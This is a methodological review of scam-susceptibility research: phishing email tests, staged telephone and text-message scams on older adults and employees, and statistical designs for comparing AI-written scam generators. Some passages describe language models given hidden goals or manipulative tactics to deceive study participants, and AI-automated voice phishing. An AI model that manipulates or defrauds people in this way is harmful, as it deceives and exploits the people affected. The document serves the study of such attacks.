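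The researchers call this the PHishing Internet Task (PHIT). Its score runs from 0 to 3, with one point each for opening at least one email, clicking at least one link and submitting information at least once. Someone who clicked one link in a month gets the same score as someone who clicked forty, and opening an email earns a point even though it is hardly compliance. The task includes no honest emails, so it cannot separate people who recognised the phishing from people who ignore most of their mail. Although the researchers took steps to get past spam filters, some emails may never have reached the inbox, so a low score may partly reflect low exposure.

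Older participants did worse on both measures. In the S-PEST, d′ was lower by 0.008 per year of age, or 0.4 over 50 years. For an unbiased person with Erin's d′ of 1.35, that drop would mean catching 68% of phishing emails instead of 75%. In the inbox task, being 50 years older multiplied the odds of a higher (worse) score by about 3.9, although the confidence interval runs from under 2 to over 9. These are differences between people of different ages, not changes in the same people over time, so growing up without email may explain part of them.

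Working memory mattered too, but only among older people with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This finding is less certain because only 46 participants carried the variant, the researchers tested seven cognitive abilities, and the results were barely significant (P = 0.036 and 0.042).

### What a correlation of −0.21 means

People with a higher d′ in the laboratory tended to have lower scores in the inbox task. Among 182 people, the correlation was −0.21 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.34 to −0.07, P = 0.006), so the two measures share about 4% of their variance.

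This is reasonable evidence that the test measures something related to real behaviour. The underlying relationship is probably stronger than −0.21, because random error in both measures weakens the correlation. Researchers can estimate how much stronger if they know how reliable each measure is. But age may account for part of the correlation, because it is related to both scores and the sample included teenagers and 90-year-olds. The test might be less informative among people of the same age.

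Pehlivanoglu and colleagues hope to develop the S-PEST into a diagnostic tool for clinics, but its correlation of 0.21 with real-life results is much too weak for that. If both scores followed bell curves, 57% of the people in the worse half on the laboratory test would also be in the worse half in real life, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The study also doesn't show that the test can predict anything, because participants took it after the month of emails. Neither measure involved losing money, and the study didn't test how the same people would respond to a phone call or a long conversation.

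The correlation compares people, so it doesn't show whether the emails that seem most convincing in the laboratory also work best in real life. That question matters more to researchers who want to know whether AI-written emails are more persuasive than human ones. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that an email's suspicion ratings in the laboratory were related to how often it deceived a separate group of people in real life. A sorting test could therefore be useful for comparing messages even if it is poor at identifying vulnerable people.

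### Age, knowledge and speed

Other recent research seems to contradict the finding on age. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (Formisano, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 1,086 mostly Italian participants, who each judged ten emails in an online imitation of a mail program. Participants caught 71.6% of the phishing emails on average, and older participants tended to catch more (rank correlation 0.25). In Gavett and colleagues' experiment, too, all 12 people who refused to log in to the fake sites were over 50.

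The samples differ, however. The average age in the Italian study was 31, so its older participants were often in mid-career rather than pensioners. Detection might improve through working life and decline later. The study also reports only hits. Older participants may have caught more phishing because they were more suspicious of everything, like Farid, or because they were better at telling the emails apart. Participants also judged legitimate emails, so researchers could calculate d′ and c from the same data, though individual scores would be rough because some people saw only three phishing emails.

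The researchers also used questionnaire answers to divide participants into "High-Risk" and "Aware" users, but the groups differed less than these labels suggest. The high-risk group, 71% of the sample, caught 68.8% of the phishing emails, and the aware group caught 78.3%, or about one more in every ten. Participants' self-reported impulsiveness was not significantly related to how many they caught.

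Knowing more about security may mainly make people quicker to suspect an email, rather than better at telling phishing from genuine ones. In *The Geometry of Suspicion* (Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues, 2026), 30 young adults took a security quiz and then judged 32 phishing and 74 genuine emails. People with higher quiz scores caught more phishing (r = 0.47), but their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds apart, was not significantly higher. The sample is too small to rule out a real improvement in d′, because with 30 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant.

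The two studies also compared response times in different ways. Formisano and colleagues compared people and found that those who missed more phishing answered faster. The eye-tracking study compared emails judged by the same people, who spent an average of 15.0 seconds on the phishing emails they missed and 11.8 seconds on those they caught. Both results can be true, since careful readers may do better overall and everyone may still spend longest on the emails that are hardest to judge.

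## What happens when researchers stage a scam from a fixed script?

In the autumn of 2021, Rush University in Chicago and the FINRA Foundation staged a telephone scam to find out how people would respond. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* reports the results.

The 644 participants belonged to a long-running Rush study of ageing and had agreed to annual clinical and cognitive tests. Their average age was 85.6, and the oldest was nearly 105. Most were white women with a college-level education, and about one in eight had dementia. Like the Florida adults in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, they did not know that a staged scam was coming. The researchers sought no separate consent for the deception, and the pandemic delayed the debriefing.

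### The invented agency

The researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, which supposedly looked after files needed for Social Security pensions and Medicare health insurance. The pretext for requesting personal information was that someone had made unusual changes to the participant's file, and the agency wanted to check whether the participant had authorised them.

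The researchers sent letters on 6 October and 5 November, asking participants to confirm their account details by phone or on a website. The 223 participants with a known email address also received two emails. Between 11 October and 24 November, a live agent tried to phone each participant twice. The agent recorded the same 13 characteristics of every conversation, including those with people who called the number in the letter.

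On the first attempt, 125 people answered, and 61 more answered on the second. Another 17 called in. The researchers then sorted all 644 people into three groups.

| Group | What the participant did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement | Neither answered nor called in | 441 | 68.5% |
| Engagement | Spoke to the agent, was sceptical and gave no personal information | 97 | 15.1% |
| Conversion | Spoke without scepticism, or confirmed not having changed the account, name or address, or gave the last four digits of a Social Security number | 106 | 16.4% |

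Signs of scepticism included refusing to cooperate, questioning the caller's intentions, refusing to let the agent record the call, and asking what the task force was.

### 16% or 52%?

The published conversion rate of 16.4% is a share of everyone the researchers tried to contact. The same 106 conversions are 52% of the 203 people who spoke to the agent. The 52% rate shows how often the conversation worked once it had started, but a fraudster with a list of phone numbers would care about the 16.4% rate, because it shows what share of the list would go along.

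Susceptibility is the chance of complying once a message has arrived, so the choice between these figures depends on what counts as arriving. Postal scans confirmed that the letters reached all but three participants, which favours counting everyone. But nobody hears the agent's story from an unanswered call. DeLiema and colleagues treat answering calls from unknown numbers as behaviour that increases exposure. On that view, the 203 are the right group for judging the call itself.

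Even so, the 52% cannot be applied to the 441 people who never spoke to the agent. Some may be careful people who avoid unknown callers, and others may have been out. If all 441 had picked up, the conversion rate for the whole group could have been anywhere from 16%, if none of them converted, to 85%, if they all did. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how they would have responded.

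Some of the 441 may have responded through the fake agency's website. The researchers recorded 246 visits to the site but could link them to only 20 participants, because they could identify only visitors who entered a code from the letter or email. The groups were based on telephone calls alone, so someone who believed the letter and visited the website but missed both calls would count as not engaged.

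Of the 17 people who called in, 12 converted, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered a call. The researchers take this as a sign that people who called in were more vulnerable. That is plausible, since people who distrust a letter seldom call the number on it, but with only 17 callers the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1).

### Is "conversion" too broad?

Nearly three-quarters of the converted participants provided personal information, or about 12% of all 644 participants. Just under 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The measured success rate therefore depends as much on what counts as falling for the scam as on which participants are included in the denominator.

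| What counts as success | Of the 644 contacted | Of the 203 who spoke to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 16.4% | 52% |
| Giving personal information | 12% | about 38% |
| Giving the last four digits | just under 5% | about 15% |

Between 25 and 30 of the converted participants had not yet handed over or done anything that would help a fraudster. They took part in the call without showing doubt, perhaps because they believed the agent, but they might also have been polite or had trouble following. Some participants who did believe the agent may also have been misclassified as sceptical. The study counted it as scepticism when participants asked what the task force was, but almost anyone might ask that about an agency they had never heard of.

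The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes an earlier experiment that used a finer scale. Volunteers telephoned people who had fallen for telemarketing scams and warned them about either the scam they would later face or a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a fake offer to help them apply for a government grant, for a $279 fee. Participants only had to agree to receive a package containing an invoice, not pay during the call. The researchers scored each answer as unequivocal acceptance, sceptical acceptance, ambivalent refusal or unequivocal refusal.

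Both warnings reduced unequivocal acceptance compared with no warning. The warning about the same scam also produced more unequivocal refusals, whereas the warning about a different scam produced more sceptical acceptances. Counting only how many people agreed to take the package would have missed part of that second effect, because it would have included people who accepted with doubts, and those doubts might matter when the invoice arrives.

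The Rush researchers believe their estimate is too low. Real fraudsters impersonate agencies that people know, and they apply more pressure than the agent did. The participants were also unusually well educated. These are good reasons, but the estimate could also be too high. People who have let researchers test them every year may be more willing than most to answer an official-sounding stranger's questions. The invented name may also have helped in some calls, because no public warning could have mentioned it.

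The results are also hard to compare directly with those of surveys. The researchers write that their results far exceed survey findings, and they cite an estimate that 1 in 18 cognitively intact older Americans falls victim to financial fraud each year. That estimate covers people who were actually defrauded, while most of the converted participants had reached only an earlier step.

### Which traits went with conversion?

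The groups differed most clearly in scam awareness. The researchers probably measured it with the five-statement Susceptibility to Scams scale, since higher scores mean less awareness. Converted participants averaged 2.55, sceptical ones 2.25, and those who did not engage 2.17. The groups overlapped considerably. If the scores follow bell curves and we pick one converted participant and one sceptic at random, the converted participant would be less aware only about 61% of the time.

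Sceptical participants also scored highest on financial literacy, averaging 80.0% correct answers, compared with 72.8% for converted participants and 74.7% for those who did not engage. They had the highest cognitive scores too, but these were clearly higher only than those of people who did not engage. About 4% of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14% of each of the other groups. People with severe impairment may be less able to answer a call, so not engaging doesn't always reflect caution.

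The findings on literacy and cognition are weaker than the one on awareness. When the researchers left out the 82 people with dementia, neither difference was still statistically significant. They also compared the groups on 20 characteristics, and chance alone would produce about one difference significant at the 5% level. The difference in awareness, with P below 0.001, is much harder to dismiss as chance.

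The groups did not differ significantly in age, sex, education, income, trust, depressive symptoms, willingness to take risks or loneliness, although lonelier people had found scams more credible in Beach and colleagues' scenarios. Nearly all the participants were old, so the finding on age cannot show how older people compare with younger adults.

Self-reported past victimisation did not predict who converted. Of the people who converted, 6.7% said they had been victims of fraud before, compared with 12.6% of the sceptics and 8.5% of those who did not engage. There were only 56 past victims in total, so the differences could be due to chance. Having lost money once may also have made some people more careful.

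### What a script keeps the same

A script fixes the pretext, the request, their order and the scoring rule, but a live call can still vary more than an email. The agent may sound warmer in some calls than in others, and has to improvise when asked something the script doesn't cover. A participant who has just read the letter may also interpret the call differently from one who threw it away.

When the call is a recording, no agent can improvise. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues had an automatic dialler call 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University. They prepared ten versions of a scam call, using human or synthetic voices, and randomly assigned 300 numbers to each. The recording asked people to press 1 to continue and then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only whether they pressed any digits,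 not which ones.

| Scoring rule | People | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed 1 to continue | 256 | 8.53% |
| Entered at least one digit for the Social Security number | 148 | 4.93% |
| Entered digits and did not later say they were unconvinced ("possibly tricked") | 111 | 3.70% |
| Said afterwards that the scam had convinced them | 35 | 1.17% |

Tu and colleagues preferred the "possibly tricked" measure because some people said they had entered false numbers. But only 72 people answered when asked whether the scam had convinced them, and 37 said it had not. The measure counts as tricked everyone who did not answer that question. If the people who did not answer had split the same way as those who did, the total would be about 72 (2.4%) rather than 111. The answers are also uncertain, because participants had just learned that the call was a test and had a reason to say they had seen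 through it.

The choice of script made a large difference to how many people were possibly tricked, from 0.33% for a call about an unclaimed tax refund to 10.33% for one about withheld pay that showed a plausible department name on the screen. When both calls used the same local area code and the same kind of synthetic voice, a threatened tax lawsuit possibly tricked 6 of 300 people, while a warning about withheld pay possibly tricked 21. The withheld-pay story suited university employees better, much like phishing emails that score high on premise alignment. The 16.4% from the Rush experiment comes from one pretext, so a different one might have produced a very different rate among the same people.

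Tu and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that faking the caller ID is highly effective. Adding the department name to the caller ID raised the number of people possibly tricked from 21 to 31 of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. A toll-free area code did better than a Washington one, with 12 people compared with 2, and that difference remained significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

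A recording keeps the caller's words the same, but the conditions around the calls can still change. Most of the calls reached voicemail. Within five hours of the start, the university's journalism school had warned its staff by email and the telephone office had begun to block some of the calls. Complaints then stopped the experiment for about 12 hours. So participants called on different days could have had quite different chances of hearing the message, or of hearing about it from a colleague first.

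In each experiment, about 5% of the people contacted gave the digits or appeared to, but the experiments differ too much to show that a recording is as persuasive as a live agent. The Rush agent tried each person twice and reached almost a third of them, the populations were very different, and the recording accepted any digits, even false ones.

### When almost nobody complies

A later telephone experiment shows why researchers should talk to participants as well as count their key presses. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Evans and colleagues (2024) called 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people with recorded scams about interest rates or Social Security. Some recordings began with a short spoken warning, some began with a longer one that explained the scam, and others had no warning.

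Only two people pressed 1. Both were blind and had heard the longer warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. The other wanted to waste the scammer's time to protect someone more vulnerable. An automatic count would have recorded both as successes for the scam, though neither person had simply been deceived.

Even without a warning, nobody who heard a scam pressed 1, so there was no compliance for a warning to reduce. The low number therefore doesn't show that the warnings work, although Sharevski and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. To test a warning, researchers need a script that deceives a reasonable number of people in the comparison group, or a far larger sample.

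### Text messages and email

Text messages are easier to standardise than calls because nobody has to read them aloud. For *Users Really Do Respond To Smishing* (2022), researchers sent 265 people fake messages from a set of eight and recorded whether they clicked a link, replied or called a number. They report that 16.92% had "potentially" fallen for the attack. That percentage matches 44 out of 260 people but no whole number out of 265, so the researchers may have left a few people out of the calculation. A reply also doesn't necessarily mean that someone fell for the scam, because people sometimes reply to ask who is writing or to tell the sender to stop.

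*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraudulent texts, reports that the scam succeeded with 4.17% of people aged 18 to 24 and 25% of those over 45. In a separate laboratory study, age made little difference to how well people told real messages from fraudulent ones. The reviewers suggest that caution rather than skill protects younger people, which would be a difference in response bias, not in d′. The 4.17% figure may come from very few people, though, since one success among 24 participants would produce it.

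Workplace phishing simulations provide much larger samples. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) analyses 192,840 emails sent to 19,341 university employees over nearly four years. Recipients clicked the link in 12.47% of cases, but when the test also asked for login details, 2.99% provided them. An employer could report either number as its staff's failure rate.

In the same data, one test was only a limited guide to how a person would respond to the next. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Some of those who did not click again may have learned from the training page that appeared after their first click, and the next email may have been easier to recognise.

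### Listening instead of answering

The review by Hanoch and colleagues calls for studying scams in real time, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Several telephone studies published in 2026 instead gave participants a recording, a transcript or a video. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used four scripted scam openings of 42 to 58 words, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds, with the "ums" and pauses written in. This controls the length and wording, but the clips end before the caller asks for sensitive information, so they cannot be used to measure compliance.

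In a Korean experiment described in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a video of a simulated voice phishing call and answered questions at each stage. Asking at each stage can show when people become suspicious, which a single score for the whole call cannot. But the questions may also prompt suspicion, and the caller in the video cannot react to the viewer. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), an AI caller held live conversations, but with volunteers who played a role and used invented personal data.

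Rates from such studies can be misleadingly close to those from covert tests. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* reports an overall compliance rate of 16.5%, almost the same as Rush's. But its participants heard a recording or read a transcript and said whether they would comply, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance.

| Study | What counted | Among whom | Rate |
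|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* | Speaking without scepticism, or giving certain information | Older adults contacted, including those who never answered | 16.4% |
| *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* | Saying "yes" or "unsure" about complying | Adults who heard or read a scam | 16.5% |
| *Users Really Do Respond To Smishing* | Potentially falling for a fake text | People sent the texts | 16.9% |

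To compare these rates, readers would need each study to report how many people received each message, how many responded, and how many took each requested step. They could then apply the same scoring rule and denominator to every study, although the scams would still differ.

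## What changes when a model writes and conducts the conversation?

Once a language model writes the text, participants in the same study no longer all face the same attempt at deception. How much the attempts differ depends on how much freedom the researchers give the model.

### Three steps away from a fixed script

In the simplest design, the model writes many variants of one message. The variants share a scenario (the pretext, the request and the channel) but differ in wording, length and tone. Researchers can generate them in advance, read them all and assign them at random. Each variant is still a fixed text, and several people can receive the same one.

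The model can also tailor each variant to its recipient, for example by mentioning the person's job or a recent post. Normally, only that person would receive the text. It may be more convincing if the model knew more about the recipient, so people who publish a lot about themselves may face a harder test than people who publish little.

In a dialogue, the model also adapts to each reply. For example, one participant asks for proof of identity and gets a long explanation, while another asks what to do next and gets the request immediately. Two conversations that began with the same sentence may have little else in common after a few turns, and some researchers have let such chats run for a week. Each participant therefore takes a different test, which depends partly on their own replies.

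| Design | Who gets the same text | What researchers can check in advance | How the participant affects the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Everyone | The whole text | Not at all |
| Many variants | A few people, or one | Every variant | Not at all |
| Tailored variants | Usually one person | Every variant | Through their personal details |
| Adaptive dialogue | One person | The instructions and perhaps the opening | With every reply |

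### Comparing generators instead of texts

A study of adaptive dialogues has no common text to compare, but it does have a common generator, which is the combination of model version, instructions and settings that produces the conversations. For a generator g in a scenario s, researchers can estimate the expected compliance:

C(g, s) = average of P(comply) over people and variants

If half of a generator's variants each persuade 10% of people and the other half each persuade 30%, its expected compliance is 20%. In a dialogue, the average covers all the conversations the generator might have with each person. The result applies only to one scenario and one population, since a generator may be good at imitating a bank but poor at imitating a relative.

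The same model can serve as two different generators if it is given different instructions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and had it chat with participants for at least five turns. They also told it to use specific manipulative tactics in one condition but not in the other. The difference between the conditions shows the effect of telling the model to use those tactics, regardless of what it then wrote to each person.

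*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that researchers can randomly assign a prompt, a conversation partner or a set of rules for replying, but not the conversation itself. It therefore calls the difference between conditions an intention-to-treat effect. The term comes from medicine, where researchers include everyone they assigned to a drug in the comparison, even those who never took it. Researchers who stage a scam likewise have to count the participants who hung up at once and the chats in which the model strayed from its goal.

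Researchers usually also want to know things like which tactics worked. Sorting the finished transcripts by tactic and comparing how often people complied can give the wrong answer. Suppose a generator reassures only people who express doubts. Of 100 trusting participants, 30 comply. Of 100 doubters, 10 comply with reassurance, and 5 would have complied without it. Reassurance has doubled compliance among the doubters, yet the compliance rate is 10% in transcripts that contain it and 30% in those that don't. To measure the effect of reassurance, researchers have to randomly assign some participants to a generator instructed not to reassure anyone. In this example, 17.5% of those participants would comply, compared with 20% of those assigned to the original generator.

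Tailoring causes a similar problem, because the model matches texts to people instead of assigning texts at random. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that such matching doesn't bias a comparison between conditions as long as people are randomly assigned, although it tends to make the comparison less precise. The matching also makes individual results hard to interpret, since someone may comply because they are susceptible or because the model had a lot of information about them. To find out what tailoring adds, researchers could send some participants a text tailored to somebody else.

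### How much do lures differ?

Psychologists faced the problem of varying texts long before language models existed. In 1973, Herbert H. Clark criticised researchers for testing people on a few words and then drawing conclusions about language in general, using statistics that allowed for differences between people but not between words. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a brain-imaging study that compares "chair", "house" and "tree" with "run", "pay" and "speak". Its results may hold for those six words but not for nouns and verbs in general.

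A study that compares one AI-written email with one human-written email may show only that one email was better than the other. This problem is more serious when emails of the same kind vary a lot.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the click rates for all ten emails in the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health and groups the emails into five lures, or deceptive stories.

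| Lure | Emails and click rates |
|---|---|
| Problem with an account | Outlook password 1.8%, login account 1.9% |
| Shared work document | Microsoft document 9.0%, OneDrive 9.2%, Docusign 9.6% |
| Change to benefits | Open enrolment 7.6%, vacation policy 30.8% |
| Change to workplace rules | Building evacuation 10.3%, dress code 27.7% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 18.6% |

The click rates of the ten emails have a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Chance accounts for little of this spread, because each email went to at least 4,900 people. Differences in timing and recipients may also explain some of it, since the emails went out in different months and some reached only certain groups. The trial tested anti-phishing training, which lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 points, while the click rates of the two emails about benefits differ by 23 points.

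Grouping the emails by lure hardly reduces the spread. Within the four lures with more than one email, the pooled standard deviation is still 9.2 points. But the three emails about shared documents are within 0.7 points of each other, so emails with similar stories can also perform almost identically. Variants of a single scenario have more in common than an email about open enrolment and one about vacations, so they will usually vary less than the ten emails did. Researchers need to measure this variation for each scenario.

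### One script or fifty

Suppose researchers compare two generators in one scenario. Each arm, or group assigned to one generator, has 200 people, and about 20% of them comply. Compliance varies between scripts with a standard deviation of 8 points, somewhat less than in the hospital data. The difference between the arms then has two sources of random error:

From people: √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.04, or 4 points

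From scripts: √(2 × 8² ÷ number of scripts per arm) points

The total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Scripts per arm | Error from people | Error from scripts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The totals are slightly too high, because the 4 points from people already include a little of the variation between scripts. The exact figure for 50 scripts is 4.2.

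With one script per arm, a conventional analysis would give a standard error of 4 points when the real one is 12. It would show a significant difference at the 5% level about half the time, even if the two generators were equally persuasive. Increasing the sample to 2,000 people per arm would raise this to about 83%, because the analysis would then measure the difference between those two particular scripts very precisely. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues, ignoring the variation between stimuli likewise overstated the evidence most when there were many participants and few stimuli.

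In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend mixed models, which treat both the participants and the stimuli as random samples. This corrects the standard error but doesn't make up for a shortage of scripts. If one generator were truly 10 points more persuasive than the other, an experiment with one script per arm would detect the difference only about 14% of the time, even with unlimited participants. An experiment with 50 scripts and only 200 people per arm would detect the difference about 64% of the time. Researchers who used one script per arm would also need other studies to estimate how much scripts vary, because their own data couldn't show it.

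The best design for this comparison gives every participant a different variant. Judd and colleagues show that this always has more statistical power than giving everyone the same set, if the number of responses per person stays the same. Westfall and colleagues add that the conventional analysis is then correct, since each person's result already reflects the variation between texts. Until recently, this design was often impractical because it required so many texts. In one example from the 2017 review, 30 participants who each respond to 15 items would need 450 items instead of 15. A language model can write 450 variants in minutes, which makes the design easier to use.

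The variants have to be a random sample of what the generator produces. If researchers generate 100 texts and use the ten they find most convincing, they are testing the model together with their own judgment. This may be realistic, since a fraudster could also select the best texts, but it doesn't measure expected compliance with the generator's texts alone. The same applies when people edit the texts, as Winokur and colleagues did with the emails ChatGPT wrote for NEST-Phish.

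### From one scenario to many

Wells and Windschitl (1999) use the term "stimulus sampling" for testing several examples of a category instead of one. Fifty variants of a fake parcel notice from one generator are a good sample of that generator's parcel notices, but only one example of a scam. Tal Yarkoni argues more broadly in *The Generalizability Crisis* that most statistical tests in psychology don't match the verbal claims researchers base on them. The claim that AI-written scams are more persuasive covers many models, instructions, pretexts and populations, but few experiments vary more than one or two of these.

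Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a method for deciding what to vary in a study. Researchers list the sources of variation they want to generalise over, such as people, variants, scenarios and raters. They run a first study to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in results, then use the estimates to decide how many of each to include in the next study.

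Suppose the first generator's lead over the second varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 6 points. An experiment with 50 variants per arm in one scenario estimates the lead in that scenario with a standard error of 4.3 points. Its standard error as an estimate of the average lead across scenarios is √(4.3² + 6²), or 7.4 points. Adding more variants of the same scenario cannot reduce that error below 6 points, but spreading the same people and variants over four scenarios would reduce it to √(4.3² + 3²), or 5.2 points.

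### Item-response theory

Measuring individual people is harder than comparing generators. If two people have had different conversations and only one complied, the conversation may have been more persuasive or the person more susceptible. Designers of school tests face a similar problem when pupils answer different questions, and they use item-response theory to solve it. The common two-parameter model gives the chance of compliance as

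P(comply) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the person's susceptibility and b is the script's difficulty, both on the same scale. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises with susceptibility. A simpler version, the Rasch model, estimates only each item's difficulty, as *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) explains.

The parameter b, which in a school test measures how hard a question is to answer correctly, measures in a staged scam how hard it is for the script to get someone to comply. A persuasive script therefore has a *low* b. This is easy to confuse with the NIST Phish Scale, where a "very difficult" email is one that people have trouble recognising as phishing.

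With a set to 1, two people and two scripts might give these chances of compliance:

| | Persuasive script (b = 1.4) | Weaker script (b = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Less susceptible person (θ = 0) | 20% | 10% |
| More susceptible person (θ = 1) | 40% | 23% |

The more susceptible person is about as likely to comply with the weaker script as the less susceptible person is to comply with the more persuasive one. Researchers need to know b to tell the two people apart.

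Researchers normally estimate an item's difficulty, b, from many people's responses to it. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025), a study of educational test questions, excluded every question with fewer than 100 responses because the estimates would have been unstable. This removed 1,425 of the 3,040 questions that had no reading passage. A conversation that happens only once has a single yes-or-no response. The chance of that response depends only on the difference between the person's susceptibility, θ, and b, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. Researchers therefore can't estimate 200 susceptibilities and 200 difficulties from 200 such conversations without further assumptions.

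### Estimating difficulty for a whole scenario

One solution is to estimate a single difficulty parameter, b, for each scenario and treat the variants as versions of the same item. Test designers did this before language models, using automatic item generation, in which a program fills a template with different numbers, names or pictures. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) modelled the difficulty of each problem, rather than each version, in a physics course where 256 students received different versions of the same problems.

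A template limits how much the variants of a message can differ, but a language model may change how urgent the message sounds or how early the request comes, making one variant much more persuasive than another. Researchers can allow for this by modelling each variant's difficulty as the scenario's average plus a random deviation. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) describes a related method for reading tests, where questions about the same passage share a random effect because their answers tend to be correlated.

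The drawback is less information about each person. Someone who resisted may have received an unusually weak variant, so the estimate of that person's susceptibility has to be less certain.

### Anchor scripts

Another solution is to include a few fixed scripts, called anchors, in every study. In an invented example, two studies test different generators on different people but use the same anchor:

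| | Complied with the anchor | Complied with the generated variants | Odds compared with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study | 10% | 20% | 2.25 times |
| 2026 study | 20% | 30% | 1.71 times |

Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The 2026 generator had a higher compliance rate than the 2025 generator, but the unchanged anchor's rate also rose that year, which suggests the participants were more susceptible. Relative to the anchor, the 2025 generator was more persuasive than the 2026 generator. If the 2026 generator had been tested on the 2025 participants, we would expect it to persuade about 16% of them instead of 20%.

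Designers of school tests routinely link different exams through shared questions in this way. Anchors are harder to use in staged scams. A person who has just discovered one fake message will be more suspicious of the next, so it may be better to send the anchor to a separate, randomly chosen group. The comparison also assumes that the anchor is equally persuasive in both studies. A script about a tax refund may work better in tax season, and almost any script will work less well after newspapers have warned about it. Using several anchors helps reveal these shifts, because the persuasiveness of an outdated anchor will change more than that of the others.

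### Random effects for people and variants

The third solution is a mixed model that estimates how much people and variants each contribute:

log-odds of complying = generator + scenario + person + variant

The person and variant terms are random deviations, and the statistical model estimates how widely each varies. It can separate the two only if people receive more than one message and each variant goes to more than one person. This overlap can be incomplete. *Enhanced Learning with Web-Assisted Education* (2013) describes an online course in which a program assigned questions at random. Students saw some questions more than once and others not at all, but the researchers could still estimate how difficult the questions were. With adaptive dialogues, no two people receive the same variant, so differences between variants can't be separated from differences between people.

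The hospital trial used a mixed model with a random effect for each employee, but treated the ten emails as fixed. Strictly speaking, its findings on training therefore apply only to those ten emails, and the effect varied between them. Training was associated with a fall in clicks on the login email from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but about 31% of people clicked the vacation email with or without training.

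Even with a good model, a single conversation is weak evidence of how susceptible a person is. The 20 phishing emails in Kleitman and colleagues' test had an alpha of 0.80, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.17 between people's results on any two emails. In the hospital trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth month, so a test with one email would have missed most of the people who eventually clicked.

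### Can a model estimate the difficulty itself?

If a language model could judge how persuasive each conversation was, researchers wouldn't need hundreds of responses to each one. Educational researchers have tested this idea on exam questions, where they can check the model's estimates against real answers. They want an alternative to the usual field tests because reviewing the quality of new questions can take several months or even a year, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026).

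*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which uses questions from Brazil's national exam, finds that models can help screen questions if researchers first correct the models' systematic errors. But the models are "not yet reliable oracles of difficulty", and their estimates changed noticeably when the instructions changed. The paper recommends checking that a model can evaluate questions before using it to write them, and still testing the selected questions on people.

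Models may also fail to produce the intended difficulty. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), researchers gave students a 17-question exam written by GPT-4o. The average discrimination was 0.75 and the average difficulty was −4.31. The researchers call these values acceptable and similar to those of human-written tests, but according to the formula, an average student would answer a question with these values correctly about 96% of the time. Such an exam is too easy to tell most students apart. A staged scam that almost everyone resisted would have the same problem, even if every message were fluent and realistic.

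### Does every variant make the same request?

Unlike a fixed script, a generator may leave out the request, ask for a phone number instead of a password, add a warning about scams, or refuse to write the message. If 10 of 50 variants contain no request and the other 40 persuade 25% of people, the overall compliance rate will be 20%.

Researchers can read the variants before the test and reject faulty ones, preferably by a written rule and without knowing which generator wrote them. The test then measures the generator and this filter together. Researchers shouldn't remove variants after seeing how people responded, because they may find more faults in the ones that failed to persuade.

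Variants can also differ in ways unrelated to the study's purpose. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses a model to change one feature of a text, for example by making it angrier, "while preserving all other properties". According to the paper, the rewritten texts may not fully achieve this. If an angrier email is also longer and puts its link nearer the top, a higher click rate doesn't show that anger caused the extra clicks. Researchers can check for some of these differences by comparing the variants' length, reading level, number of links and position of the request.

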